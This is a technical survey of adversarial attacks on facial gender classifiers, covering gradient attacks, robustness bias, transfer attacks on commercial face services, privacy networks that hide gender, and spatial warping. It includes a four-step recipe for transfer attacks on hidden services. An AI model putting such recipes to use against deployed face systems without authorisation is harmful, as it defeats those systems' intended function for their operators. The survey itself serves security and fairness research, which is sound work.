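The attacker doubles the weight w until the label flips, then uses binary search to find the smallest w that still flips it. FFA does not need the true label. It also keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries, so unimportant pixels hardly change, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount.

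The researchers used 1,000 training images, which gave 40,000 labels to attack. They considered a change imperceptible if the original and altered pictures scored at least 0.95 on a similarity measure that aligns the two and then compares their structure. They rounded the altered pictures to whole brightness levels so the attacks would still work after the pictures were saved as image files. The iterative versions of the attacks computed a new gradient after each small step.

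| Correct labels flipped | One gradient, any change | One gradient, similarity ≥ 0.95 | Iterative, any change | Iterative, similarity ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, separate networks | 41.8% | 23.0% | 56.6% | 40.5% |
| FFA, separate networks | 47.2% | 36.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% |
| FFA, one network for all attributes | 55.3% | 44.0% | 84.3% | 73.8% |

Even with no limit on how visible the changes to the image could be, moving in a straight line along one gradient never crossed the decision boundary for more than half the labels on the separate networks. Recomputing the gradient improved every method. These results pool 40 attributes, so they are not rates for gender alone.

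In 2016, Rozsa and colleagues could flip "Big Nose" and "Young" for most images on the separate networks, but could not flip "Wavy Hair" or "Wearing Necklace" for any. They took this as evidence that some of the networks were robust, and called it surprising.

Their later results weaken that reading. They could flip nearly every attribute on the single network for all attributes, which was slightly more accurate. Changing only the loss function also mattered. The original networks used a squared loss, (f(x) − y)², with targets of +1 and −1. Networks with a standard softmax loss were about as accurate, but FFA could imperceptibly flip 23,791 of their labels with one gradient, up from 16,021. Both counts include wrong labels as well as right ones.

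Squared loss can make FGSM push the score in the wrong direction. If the correct score is +1 and the network returns 1.2, FGSM increases the loss by raising the score further, which moves it away from the decision boundary. This may explain some of FGSM's failures, so the robustness of attributes that never flipped is still unproven.

The same method can correct mistakes. Rozsa and colleagues define a "natural adversarial" image as an unaltered photograph that a network mislabels but would label correctly after an imperceptible change. In one example, the gender network labelled a man as a woman until they added a faint pattern to the photograph. Such changes could correct nearly 73% of the separate networks' errors on the training images, while changes of the same quality could flip 37% of correct labels. On the single network, 95% of errors were correctable.

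Mistakes probably flip more easily because many of them lie just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Of 2,918 such errors early in training, 1,639 were still natural adversarial examples when training ended.

### Newer models

Work from 2026 gives newer baselines but fewer results for gender classifiers under attack. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared three open classifiers on 739 unaltered studio portraits from the Chicago Face Database. FairFace got the gender right in 97.0% of cases, InsightFace in 86.7% and DeepFace in 81.5%. In the comparison posted on Hugging Face, InsightFace did better than FairFace on UTKFace, so the ranking depends on the photographs even without an attack.

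In Rozsa and colleagues' experiments, the more accurate network was easier to attack, so FairFace's lead in accuracy does not mean that it would withstand PGD better.

The 2026 thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* runs FGSM and PGD on a ResNet-50 face classifier that predicts ethnicity rather than gender. It treats a larger loss of accuracy for one demographic group as a form of bias in itself.

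### Groups that lie closer to the boundary

A classifier can have the same clean accuracy on two groups and yet be fooled by smaller changes to one group's images. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. They plot accuracy against attack budget separately for each group, using each face's distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that would flip its label. In their illustration, a classifier labels every point correctly, but the same attack can flip the labels of 70% of one group and only 30% of the other.

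For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of its gradient. For the three-pixel picture, this is 1.6 / √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 6.5 in the L2 norm. *FaiR-N* (2020) cites a similar formula from earlier work as an approximation for neural networks, but replaces it with one that takes less computation during training. A face can therefore be close to the boundary either because its score is close to zero or because the score changes steeply around it.

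Nanda and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on the distance from a picture to a network's decision boundary, because the boundary is too complicated for the distance to be measured exactly. For the upper bound they used DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, two gradient attacks that look for the smallest change that flips a label. The true distance cannot be greater than the change an attack finds. For the lower bound they used randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of a picture and calculates a radius within which the averaged prediction almost certainly stays the same. That radius applies to the averaged model, not the original one, so the two bounds are not strictly comparable.

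They applied these methods to several networks trained on UTKFace. In every network, Black people's faces tended to be closer to the decision boundary and Asian people's faces further away. In one example, an L2 change of 0.5 altered the prediction for a Black woman but not for a White man. Some other groups were more robust in one network and less so in another, which suggests that both the data and the model matter. Networks pretrained on general photographs showed differences between groups after one epoch of training on the face data, so part of the bias may come from pretraining.

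The UTKFace networks predicted age group, not gender, and faces near the boundary between two age groups may not be near the boundary between "male" and "female". The same caution applies to *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), which measured how the average distance on UTKFace changed when models that predict ethnicity and age were trained with more weight on fairness.

A gender classifier that leans towards one label probably has a robustness bias too. DeepFace labelled nearly all the male cricketers correctly but only 56% of the women, so many of the women it got right may have had scores only just on the "female" side. A small change to the image would then turn those labels to "male", while changing the men's labels to "female" would take a larger one.

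## Gradient attacks carried over to commercial services

An attacker without a copy of Amazon's or Baidu's gender classifier can use a transfer attack, which alters a picture using gradients computed on a surrogate model. The weakness is that the attacker optimises the picture for the surrogate instead of the commercial classifier. In the most detailed test on commercial gender classifiers, the services still labelled more than 90% of the altered pictures correctly on average.

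### From the surrogate to the hidden service

A transfer attack on a gender classifier has four steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate model, either by downloading an open gender classifier or by training one on public face photographs. The attacker can also send photographs to the service, record its labels and train the surrogate to reproduce them.
2. Crop and resize the photograph to suit the surrogate, then alter it with FGSM, PGD or another white-box attack.
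3. Check that the surrogate now gives the wrong label.
4. Save the altered picture as an ordinary image file and send it to the service.

The attack itself takes one query per picture, compared with hundreds or thousands for SimBA. Mao and colleagues consider transfer attacks less powerful than query-based attacks, but cheaper and harder to notice.

The three-pixel classifier from the PGD example, with weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, can serve as a surrogate. PGD changed its label to "male" by darkening the outer pixels by 5 and brightening the middle one by 5. Suppose a service has hidden weights of 0.1, −0.2 and −0.1 and also gives the original picture a score of 1.6. The same pixel changes move its score by −0.5, −1.0 and +0.5, so the score falls only to 0.6 and the label stays "female". An attacker who knew the hidden weights would have brightened the third pixel instead, lowering the score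 to −0.4.

On a real photograph, even weak agreement between the two models can help a transferred attack. If all the weights of a linear hidden model have the same size, and the surrogate gets their signs right for a share q of the pixels, the transferred change has 2q − 1 times the effect of a white-box attack. When q is 55%, that is only 10% of the white-box effect. But on a 224 × 224 colour crop, the white-box effect is about 388 times that of random noise, so the transferred change still moves the score about 39 times as far as the noise does.

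### Shared features and lost effect

Separately trained models can respond similarly to an attack because developers often start from the same pretrained network. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, notes that many developers of vision systems retrain a standard ImageNet-trained network on their own data, and assumes that the large cloud services do the same. If so, a change that disrupts the standard network's features will also disrupt the services that depend on them.

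To exploit this, Goodman took a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, kept its feature layers fixed and retrained only the last layer. The attack was PGD with an additional term in the loss:

loss = classification loss + β × ‖L(x′) − L(x)‖₂,

where L(x) is the output of the network's last convolutional layer and β sets the weight of the new term. The attack therefore pushes the picture's high-level features away from the original as well as changing the label. It transferred better than plain PGD with the same step size. Goodman reports that it fooled the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai on more than 90% of 100 cat photographs.

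That figure needs careful interpretation because an attack counted as a success whenever the service's top label was not "cat". Microsoft labelled only 58 of the 100 unaltered photographs correctly, so the success rate against it would have been 42% without any attack. Amazon, Google and Clarifai each labelled at least 97 correctly, so the result is more convincing for them. However, the test used photographs of cats, and a gender classifier may rely on different features.

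Several things weaken an adversarial change when it is transferred to a hidden gender classifier. The service's network may have a different design from the attacker's, and its developers trained it on photographs the attacker has never seen. Resizing and JPEG compression can also remove part of the change. Goodman cites experiments in which JPEG compression reversed small adversarial changes but not larger ones.

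Face alignment adds a difficulty that general image labelling doesn't have. If the service's crop differs from the surrogate's by even one pixel, a fine pattern no longer lines up with the features the attacker targeted. Such shifts should affect broad patterns less.

A longer search on the surrogate can also make the resulting picture less likely to fool the service. Goodman attacked a combination of five networks and found that extra iterations made the change to each picture smaller and less visible. But the pictures then fitted those networks too closely and, in Goodman's view, transferred less well once a service had processed them.

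### Nine attacks on three gender services

Mao and colleagues tested how these factors affect real services by sending altered pictures to Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud Vision. They tested object labelling on all four services, but gender classification only on Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba.

For gender, the researchers trained their surrogates on 10,000 photographs from Adience, half of men and half of women, cropped to 384 by 384 pixels. They trained 18 ResNets, one for each combination of depth (18, 34 or 50 layers), starting point (pretrained on ImageNet or from scratch) and training set (the original photographs, randomly rotated and recoloured versions, or a set that included adversarial examples). They also trained a VGG-16 and an Inception V3, two other common designs, for a total of 20 surrogates. Applying nine attacks to each surrogate gave the 180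 combinations used to produce the study's 36,000 altered images.

The perturbation budget was an L-infinity norm of 0.1, which let each pixel value change by up to about 25 levels out of 255. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that people can see mild noise at this budget and describe the experiment as a stress test.

Scoring the object task was complicated because a service may return "sport" for a baseball, or several labels at once. The researchers listed the acceptable labels for each object and ignored returned labels with confidence below 50% for Amazon and Google or 10% for Baidu and Alibaba. The misclassification rate is the share of altered images for which no acceptable label remained. This criterion is stricter than Goodman's rule, under which a service fails if "cat" is only its second answer. The matching rate is the share of altered images for which the service returned the same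 wrong label as the surrogate.

For gender, the researchers simply took the answer with the higher confidence and counted errors on women and men separately. Their tables give the results as regression coefficients. Because they tested every ResNet with every attack on every service, these coefficients translate directly into averages:

| Service | Women labelled "male" | Men labelled "female" | Objects misclassified |
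|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.8% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| Baidu | 6.9% | 11.7% | 19.3% |
| Alibaba | 8.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Google | Not offered | Not offered | 23.2% |

With equal numbers of men and women, average accuracy under attack was about 97% for Amazon, 93% for Alibaba and 91% for Baidu. The accuracy of the open gender classifiers often fell below 10% in white-box tests, although some of those tests allowed larger changes.

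The averages for each attack, calculated from the same regressions, cover all three services and all 18 ResNets:

| Attack | How it works | Women labelled "male" | Men labelled "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient step | 12% | 11% |
| Step-LLC | One step towards the surrogate's least likely label | 10% | 9% |
| PGD | Ten gradient steps | 9% | 9% |
| RFGSM | A random step, then one gradient step | 7% | 7% |
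| LLC | Repeated version of Step-LLC | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Search for a small change | 3% | 5% |
| L-BFGS | Search for a small change | 3% | 5% |
| Universal perturbation | One pattern for many images | 3% | 4% |
| DeepFool | Search for the nearest boundary | 2% | 5% |

These figures are error rates on altered pictures, not drops in accuracy. Mao and colleagues don't report how often the services mislabelled the 200 original faces, or how they counted pictures in which a service found no face. The weakest attacks, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS, provide a rough baseline. They change a picture very little, so most of the errors after them are probably ones the services would have made anyway. On that assumption, FGSM added 9 or 10 percentage points to the error rate for women and about 6 for men.

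Some of those points may be due to noise rather than to the surrogate's gradients. A change of 25 levels at every pixel is substantial, and noise alone can cause many errors on commercial gender classifiers. The gender test did not include random noise of the same size for comparison.

An attacker who chose the best combination of settings would have done better than these averages. In the regressions, the most effective settings are FGSM on an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the rotated and recoloured photographs. Adding their effects gives predicted error rates of about 13% for Amazon on both men and women, 14% to 19% for Alibaba and 18% to 21% for Baidu. These are estimates from a model that explains less than two-thirds of the variation in the results.

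The choice of attack explained 34% of the variation in how often services labelled women "male", and the choice of service explained 15%. For men labelled "female", the attack explained 14% and the service 35%, largely because Baidu made many more of these errors than Amazon or Alibaba.

### Why one step can beat ten

The study's most surprising finding is that FGSM, which uses one gradient, transferred better than PGD, which uses ten. FGSM's misclassification rate was 7 points higher on objects, but for gender it was only about 4 points higher on women and 2 on men. PGD is therefore not necessarily the strongest attack on a commercial service, though it is a good way to test a model whose gradients are available.

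Mao and colleagues conclude that, in general, single-step attacks transfer better than multi-step ones. The gender results only partly support this, because RFGSM also takes a single gradient step but did worse than PGD. For errors on men, the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.09).

The comparison of Step-LLC with LLC also adds less independent support than it seems to. For gender, the least likely label is the one the surrogate did not choose. When the surrogate labels the original correctly, Step-LLC therefore moves every pixel in the same direction as FGSM. If it mislabels the original, Step-LLC moves the picture towards the correct label, which could explain its slightly lower success.

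The researchers suggest that repeated attacks use too much information specific to the surrogate, and that the gradient at the original photograph transfers best. Goodman's observation about extra iterations fits this, but the size of the change is another possible explanation.

On a 384-pixel colour crop, FGSM's change has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √442,368, or about 66.5, the largest that the L-infinity budget allows. PGD's L2 norm is usually smaller because it can move some pixel values back and forth, leaving them well inside the limit. RFGSM appears to use half its budget on the random step. If so, the random and gradient steps cancel at about half the pixel values, and the L2 norm falls to about 47.

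On objects, Mao and colleagues found that the L2 norm of a change predicted transfer much better than its L-infinity norm. The L2 norm's correlation with the misclassification rate was above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the L-infinity norm. The L-infinity correlation arose mainly because changes with a large L-infinity norm also tended to have a large L2 norm. After the researchers removed this overlap, the L-infinity correlation was slightly negative on all four services.

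They then tested the idea without gradients. They raised or lowered each value by 0.1 at random and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. Google misclassified 39.1% of the resulting pictures, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. All four rates exceed the averages for the gradient attacks. This shows that a large L2 change causes errors, but not how much the surrogate contributed, because the researchers report no rate for random patterns chosen without it.

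Mao and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for gender, but the ranking of the gender attacks is consistent with its result. FGSM and Step-LLC, which use the whole perturbation budget at every pixel, ranked highest, and the attacks that search for small changes ranked near the bottom. Comparing FGSM and PGD at the same L2 norm would show whether the number of steps matters in itself.

### Choosing a surrogate

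No surrogate design was best on objects. Attacks computed on ResNet, VGG and Inception networks each did well in some cases, although an earlier laboratory study had found that only VGG transferred well to other designs. The object comparison averages over all four services, including Google, so it does not show that the same holds for gender. The published gender regressions cover only ResNets.

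Among the ResNets, attacks on gender classifiers worked best when computed on the simplest network. Attacks computed on the 50-layer version led to an error rate about 2 points lower than those computed on the 18-layer version. For object classifiers, the number of layers made no clear difference.

Pretraining the surrogates on ImageNet also affected the two tasks differently. It raised gender errors by 1.9 points on women and 1.3 on men, but lowered the misclassification rate on objects by 1.8 points, even though it made the object surrogates more accurate. A more accurate surrogate is therefore not always closer to the hidden model in the way that matters for an attack. Mao and colleagues suggest that a simple task such as gender has fewer distinct solutions, so two accurate models are more likely to resemble each other, but they did not test this.

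Surrogate models trained on adversarial examples produced weaker attacks on commercial gender classifiers, by 2.1 points on women and 1.6 on men. The researchers play down this factor in their discussion, although both effects are statistically significant in their gender results.

Whether an attack carries over also depends on the hidden model. In a separate experiment on Adience, Mao and colleagues used their own VGG-16 gender classifier as the target so they could measure its gradients. Altered pictures fooled it more often when its score changed steeply around them. The researchers also found that photographs the surrogate mislabelled unaltered made better starting points for attacks. That result is hard to interpret because the services may have mislabelled the same difficult photographs without an attack.

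### Networks that hide gender

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for each photograph. Privacy researchers have instead trained networks that alter any photograph in one pass, aiming to hide gender from classifiers while keeping the face recognisable to a matching system. These methods are also transfer attacks, because the networks are trained without access to the target classifier.

In *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017) trained a network using two surrogate models, a gender classifier and a face matcher. The network takes a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale photograph and the average face of the person's gender. It compresses both, reconstructs the photograph, and then blends in an average face of the same gender, the opposite gender or a mixture of the two.

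Two of these versions guide the training. The gender surrogate should label the same-gender version correctly and the opposite-gender version wrongly, and the matcher should still rate the same-gender version as similar to the original. The researchers found that without this pairing, the network learned changes too specific to the one gender classifier it trained against.

A year later, *Gender Privacy* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2018) trained several such networks, each to alter a picture differently, so that at least one version would fool an unknown classifier. The user still has to choose which version to publish without knowing which classifier will process it.

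*FlowSAN* (2019) avoids that choice by applying the networks one after another. Each network trains on the previous one's altered images, against a different gender classifier. At every stage, the face matcher compares the result with the original photograph so that identity errors do not accumulate undetected. The tests used four sets of photographs and six unseen gender classifiers, one of them an unnamed commercial product.

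The results are reported as equal error rates, meaning the error rate when a classifier's cut-off is set so that it mislabels men and women equally often. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives the average over all six gender classifiers. It also gives the share of genuine pairs that four face matchers accepted when they wrongly accepted 0.1% of other pairs.

| Pictures | Gender equal error rate | Genuine pairs accepted |
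|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10% | 76.3% |
| Average of three separate networks | 23% | 64.9% |
| One of three separate networks, at random | 29% | 65.2% |
| Three networks in sequence | 49% | 61.9% |
| Five networks in sequence | 64% | 35.4% |
| Earlier method that blends faces | 46% | 9.1% |

Three networks in sequence removed nearly all the gender information that these classifiers could use, and lowered matching performance by about 14 points. These averages don't include a separate figure for the commercial product, but the researchers report near-random gender scores in almost every combination of classifier and dataset. Five networks raised the error rate to 64%, which is too high because an observer could swap the labels and be right more often than wrong.

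This effect is much larger than the one Mao and colleagues found, but the two experiments limit changes differently. *FlowSAN*'s training penalises large changes without capping them, so it has no perturbation budget to compare with Mao's budget of 0.1.

### Invisible-Face

*Invisible-Face*, a 2025 tool by Yang and colleagues, changes each brightness value by at most 8 levels out of 255 and alters only part of the face. A search first finds a small rectangle that still lets surrogate models recognise the chosen attributes. A generating network then creates a pattern for that rectangle using the surrogates' gradients.

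To make the pattern transfer, the researchers average gradients over several attributes and reduce the variation between gradients at slightly different versions of the photograph. During training, they pass the altered photograph through a network meant to remove the pattern, so the tool learns changes that survive processing.

They tested Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Face++ with about 6,000 photographs and counted a success only when the service got gender, age and expression all wrong. There is no separate rate for gender. But a lower limit follows from another of their measures, the harmonic mean of the success rate M and a naturalness score S:

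H = 2 / (1/M + 1/S).

*Invisible-Face* had an H between 0.59 and 0.66 on the four services. Since S cannot exceed 1, M must be at least H / (2 − H), which is about 0.42 when H is 0.59. An attack succeeds only if the service gets the gender wrong, so by the researchers' count each service did so on more than 40% of the altered photographs.

That would be a striking result for such small changes, and it is several times the average error rate in Mao's study. How successes were counted may explain part of the gap. A service that misses the face returns no gender, age or expression, and the definition of success doesn't specify whether a missing answer counts as wrong. If it does, the tool may often have defeated the face detector instead of the gender classifier. The count also includes attributes that the service would have got wrong on the unaltered image, although an attack succeeds only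 if all three are wrong.

FGSM and PGD did much worse than *Invisible-Face* on these services, consistent with Mao's finding that standard gradient attacks transfer poorly. Collaborative Diffusion, an image generator that redraws the face, had the highest success rate but made the pictures look much less natural. Its success rate is also harder to interpret, because a person might no longer see the original gender or age in the redrawn face either.

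### Face matching and face detection

Attacks on commercial face matching have had larger reported effects. In *ReFace*, Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022) trained a network against ten surrogate models at once to alter faces, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8 levels. Amazon's accuracy at picking the right person from a gallery of 500 fell from 82% to 16.4%. Microsoft's accuracy at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person fell from 91% to 50.1%. Half the pairs showed the same person, and Microsoft's service recognised only 2.1% of those after the attack, so it labelled almost every pair as different.

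Hussain and colleagues describe an earlier system, Face-Off, that also attacks matching but uses PGD and Carlini-Wagner separately on each photograph. In 2025, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reported a success rate above 93% against Amazon's CompareFaces at its default threshold. That attack generates a different face that the service accepts as the target person, instead of adding a faint pattern to an existing photograph.

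None of these figures predicts how well gender classifiers would withstand attack. A matcher turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts two faces as the same person if their lists are close enough, so an attacker can avoid recognition by pushing the list far enough away in any direction. An attack on a gender classifier has to move the face across the boundary between "male" and "female", and many changes that prevent a match may leave the face on the same side.

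An attacker who only wants to avoid a gender label can target the face detector instead of the gender classifier. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed printed patches to wear on the cheeks. They combined attention maps from several public face detectors, then created patterns that draw the detectors' attention away from the face. They report that, in tests with 17 participants, the patches disabled face detection in apps on four smartphones, a laptop and a surveillance camera. They did not test facial-attribute APIs.

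## Spatial attacks: rotation, shift and local warping

A spatial attack moves the pixels in a photograph instead of changing their brightness or colour. An attacker can rotate and shift the whole picture, using trial and error to find a combination that fools the classifier. They can also warp the picture locally, for example by widening the nose slightly, but this usually requires a model's gradients. The spread filter also moves pixels, but at random. Rotations and warps can both make open image classifiers fail on most pictures. A commercial gender classifier may react differently, because the service probably straightens and crops the face first.

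### Rotating and shifting the whole picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much damage rotations and shifts do to open classifiers. If (u, v) is a pixel's position relative to the centre of the picture, rotating by an angle θ and then shifting by δu and δv moves it to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

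For a pixel at (50, 20), a rotation of 10 degrees without a shift gives

u′ = 50 × 0.985 − 20 × 0.174 = 45.8
v′ = 50 × 0.174 + 20 × 0.985 = 28.4.

The pixel has moved 9.4 pixels, while the centre pixel has stayed in place. Most new positions fall between whole pixels, so the software blends neighbouring values. It fills the empty corners with black.

The attacker chooses only three numbers (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), compared with 150,528 brightness values in a 224-pixel colour crop, so they can try a grid of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Their grid had 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of each image. The attack succeeded if the classifier mislabelled any version. At $0.001 per query, the price Clarifai charged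 in an earlier experiment, the whole grid would cost about 78 cents per photograph.

The researchers used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared the full grid search with weaker searches, including one that tried ten random combinations and kept the worst.

| Accuracy of the standard network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
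| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random combinations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid of shifts only | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Grid of rotations only | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The full grid lowered accuracy by 73 points on MNIST, 90 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting on all three datasets, and combining them lowered it more than either alone. Lost image content does not explain the drops, because accuracy under the full grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet when a black border kept the whole picture in view.

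One random rotation and shift reduced accuracy far less than the grid search did because most images are misclassified at only a few combinations. An audit that rotated and shifted each MNIST digit once at random would report 94% accuracy, but an attacker who tried every combination could reduce it to 26%.

The gradient search did worse than ten random tries on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it was about as effective as a single random try. PGD usually finds a pixel change close to the worst one within a budget, but the loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes. A picture might get the wrong label at 12 and 20 degrees and the right one at 16. A gradient search climbs to the nearest peak, which may be too low to change the label. For rotations and shifts, a failed gradient attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness, and a tester should use a grid search even when the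 gradients are available.

### Warping with a flow field

A rotation preserves the distances between the parts of a face. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) removed that restriction with stAdv, an attack that moves each pixel separately. It computes a flow field, which gives each pixel in the new picture an arrow (Δu, Δv) pointing to the place in the original where it gets its value. A 224×224-pixel crop has 50,176 arrows, so the attacker sets 100,352 numbers.

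The arrows usually point between whole pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, where each weight is

(1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance).

Suppose an arrow points a quarter of the way from one column to the next and halfway between two rows. The upper two pixel values are 100 and 120, and the lower two are 140 and 160. Their weights, in the same order, are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, so the new value is 37.5 + 15 + 52.5 + 20 = 125. A slightly longer arrow changes this value only slightly, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to every arrow.

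Without a further constraint, the arrows could scramble the picture. stAdv therefore minimises

attack loss + τ × flow loss,

where the attack loss falls as the classifier moves towards the chosen wrong label, and τ sets the weight of the smoothness penalty. The flow loss adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels p and q,

√((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²).

The penalty discourages uneven stretching. If one pixel moves 0.5 to the right and its neighbour moves 0.3 to the right, the pair adds 0.2 to the penalty. If every pixel moves by the same amount, the penalty is zero however far they move.

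In white-box tests, Xiao and colleagues forced a chosen wrong label in at least 99.95% of attempts on three MNIST networks, and in 99.6% and 98.8% on two CIFAR-10 networks. The largest pixel shifts tended to lie along the edges of objects. The researchers also showed 93 people pairs of larger photographs, an original and its warped copy, for two seconds per pair. Across 2,740 answers, people chose the warped copy as the more realistic one 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the copies looked as realistic as the originals.

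In later work, *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) uses the same flow field for many images, and *SSTA* (2023) warps only a selected region of the image.

### Moving facial landmarks

On a face, an attacker can move a few meaningful points instead of every pixel. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, used software that marks 68 landmarks along the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. Their attack moves these landmarks, and a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth bending, moves the rest of the picture with them. The attacker has to set only 136 numbers. At each step, every landmark coordinate changes by

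ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to that coordinate).

This is the FGSM rule applied to positions instead of brightness. The loss also penalizes the average squared distance the landmarks have moved. This penalty discourages moving the whole face, which the smoothness penalty in stAdv does not.

Each landmark can move in any direction, so repeated steps can visibly distort a face. A second version of the attack therefore divides the landmarks into five groups: the jaw, the nose, the mouth, and each eye with its eyebrow. It shifts or stretches each group as a unit and keeps the two eyes at the same height and scale.

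The researchers tested both versions on a face-recognition network, using photographs from a dataset of 10,575 people.

| Success rate | Separate landmarks | Grouped landmarks | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 99.86% | 99.96% | 99.18% |
| Nose only | 82.5% | 89.4% | Not reported |
| Eyebrows only | 61.9% | 79.5% | Not reported |
| Eyes only | 55.6% | 83.1% | Not reported |
| Mouth only | 49.3% | 77.1% | Not reported |
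| Jaw only | 12.5% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Average time, whole face | 0.13 s | 0.25 s | 27 s |

The grouped version may have had higher success rates than the first version only because it moved the features further. Dabouei and colleagues removed its penalty on distance, so the comparison is not fair. The gain in speed is clearer, since the first version needed fewer than three steps on average and was about 215 times faster than stAdv.

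These results are for identity recognition, where any of thousands of wrong names counts as a success, so they do not give a success rate for gender. The ranking of facial regions may also differ. The jaw mattered least for identity, but it could matter more for gender because men's and women's jaws differ in shape on average. As with Latent-HSJA, a warp that makes a jaw more typical of the other sex might also change how a human viewer judges the face's gender.

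### Which spatial attacks need gradients

"Spatial" describes the change to the picture, not the attacker's access to the model.

| Attack | Numbers to choose | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of rotations and shifts | 3 | Labels, up to 775 queries |
| Worst of 10 random combinations | 3 | Scores or labels, 10 queries |
| Gradient search over rotations and shifts | 3 | Gradients |
| stAdv, on a 224-pixel crop | 100,352 | Gradients |
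| Separate landmarks | 136 | Gradients |
| Grouped landmarks | Up to 20 | Gradients |

Unlike most label-only attacks, the grid does not have to start from a picture that already has the wrong label. Its 775 versions also don't depend on the classifier's answers, so the attacker can send them all at once. This makes the grid practical even against a service that returns no score.

An attacker without access to the gradients can compute a warp on a surrogate model and apply it to the target classifier. For the grouped landmarks, it might also work to change one of the 20 numbers at a time and keep the changes that lower the returned score, as SimBA does with brightness patterns. Trying every combination of five values per number would take about 95 trillion queries. Dabouei and colleagues did not test this score-guided search.

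### Why pixel distances mislead

The L2 and L-infinity norms are computed from the differences between two images at the same coordinates. People barely notice when all the shapes in an image move together, because they look at the shapes and their arrangement. Xiao and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance even though it looks the same.

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce larger L-infinity and L2 norms than faintly changing every value. Suppose a 224 × 224 colour picture has one vertical edge, with dark hair at a brightness of 50 on one side and light skin at 200 on the other. The shift changes 224 pixels along the edge by 150 in each of three colour channels, so the L-infinity norm is 150 and the L2 norm is 150 × √672, or about 3,890. A faint change of 4 levels to every value gives norms of only 4 and about 1,552. A real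 photograph has many more edges where a shift would change pixel values.

An L-infinity or L2 budget therefore can't sensibly limit these attacks, because a budget large enough to allow a one-pixel shift also allows heavy noise. Researchers instead limit the angle and the shift, or penalise the flow. A shift limit in pixels has to be read alongside the image size, because 24 pixels is 8% of the width of a 299-pixel image but three-quarters of the width of a CIFAR-10 image.

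A visible change can also count as an adversarial attack. People would notice that a portrait is tilted by 30 degrees but still give the same answer about the person's gender.

Resistance to pixel changes is also a poor predictor of resistance to movement. Engstrom and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained to withstand L-infinity attacks had an accuracy of 1.2% under the full grid, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. Combining both kinds of attack reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate losses.

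### What a face service does to a moved picture

The open networks in these rotation tests classified the moved picture directly. A face service usually detects and aligns the face first.

If an attacker tilts a photograph by 10 degrees, the line between the eyes tilts by the same angle, and the alignment software rotates the image back. If the attacker shifts the photograph, the bounding box moves with the face. In both cases, the classifier receives almost the same crop as before, so the attack has little effect.

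*Face Detection with Feature Pyramids and Landmarks* (2019) notes that the correction is only as accurate as the landmarks. If the eyes are 64 pixels apart and the software places one 2 pixels too low, the crop is tilted by about 1.8 degrees. A grid search gives the attacker 775 chances to find a version in which the software badly misplaces a landmark, so alignment weakens the attack but does not prevent it.

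*EmotioNet Challenge* (2017), a report on a contest in recognising facial expressions, assumes that tilting a face within the picture has no effect on the result, because any face detector can easily remove the tilt. Turning the head sideways, up or down significantly affected the contestants' results. Such a turn hides part of the face, which straightening the picture can't restore.

The assumption about tilt holds only while the detector can still find the face, and detectors differ:

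- The detector in *Fast Computation of PERCLOS and Saccadic Ratio* (2015) handled tilts of up to 15 degrees. For larger tilts, the software tried copies rotated by 30 and 45 degrees in each direction, and reported no face if all of them failed.
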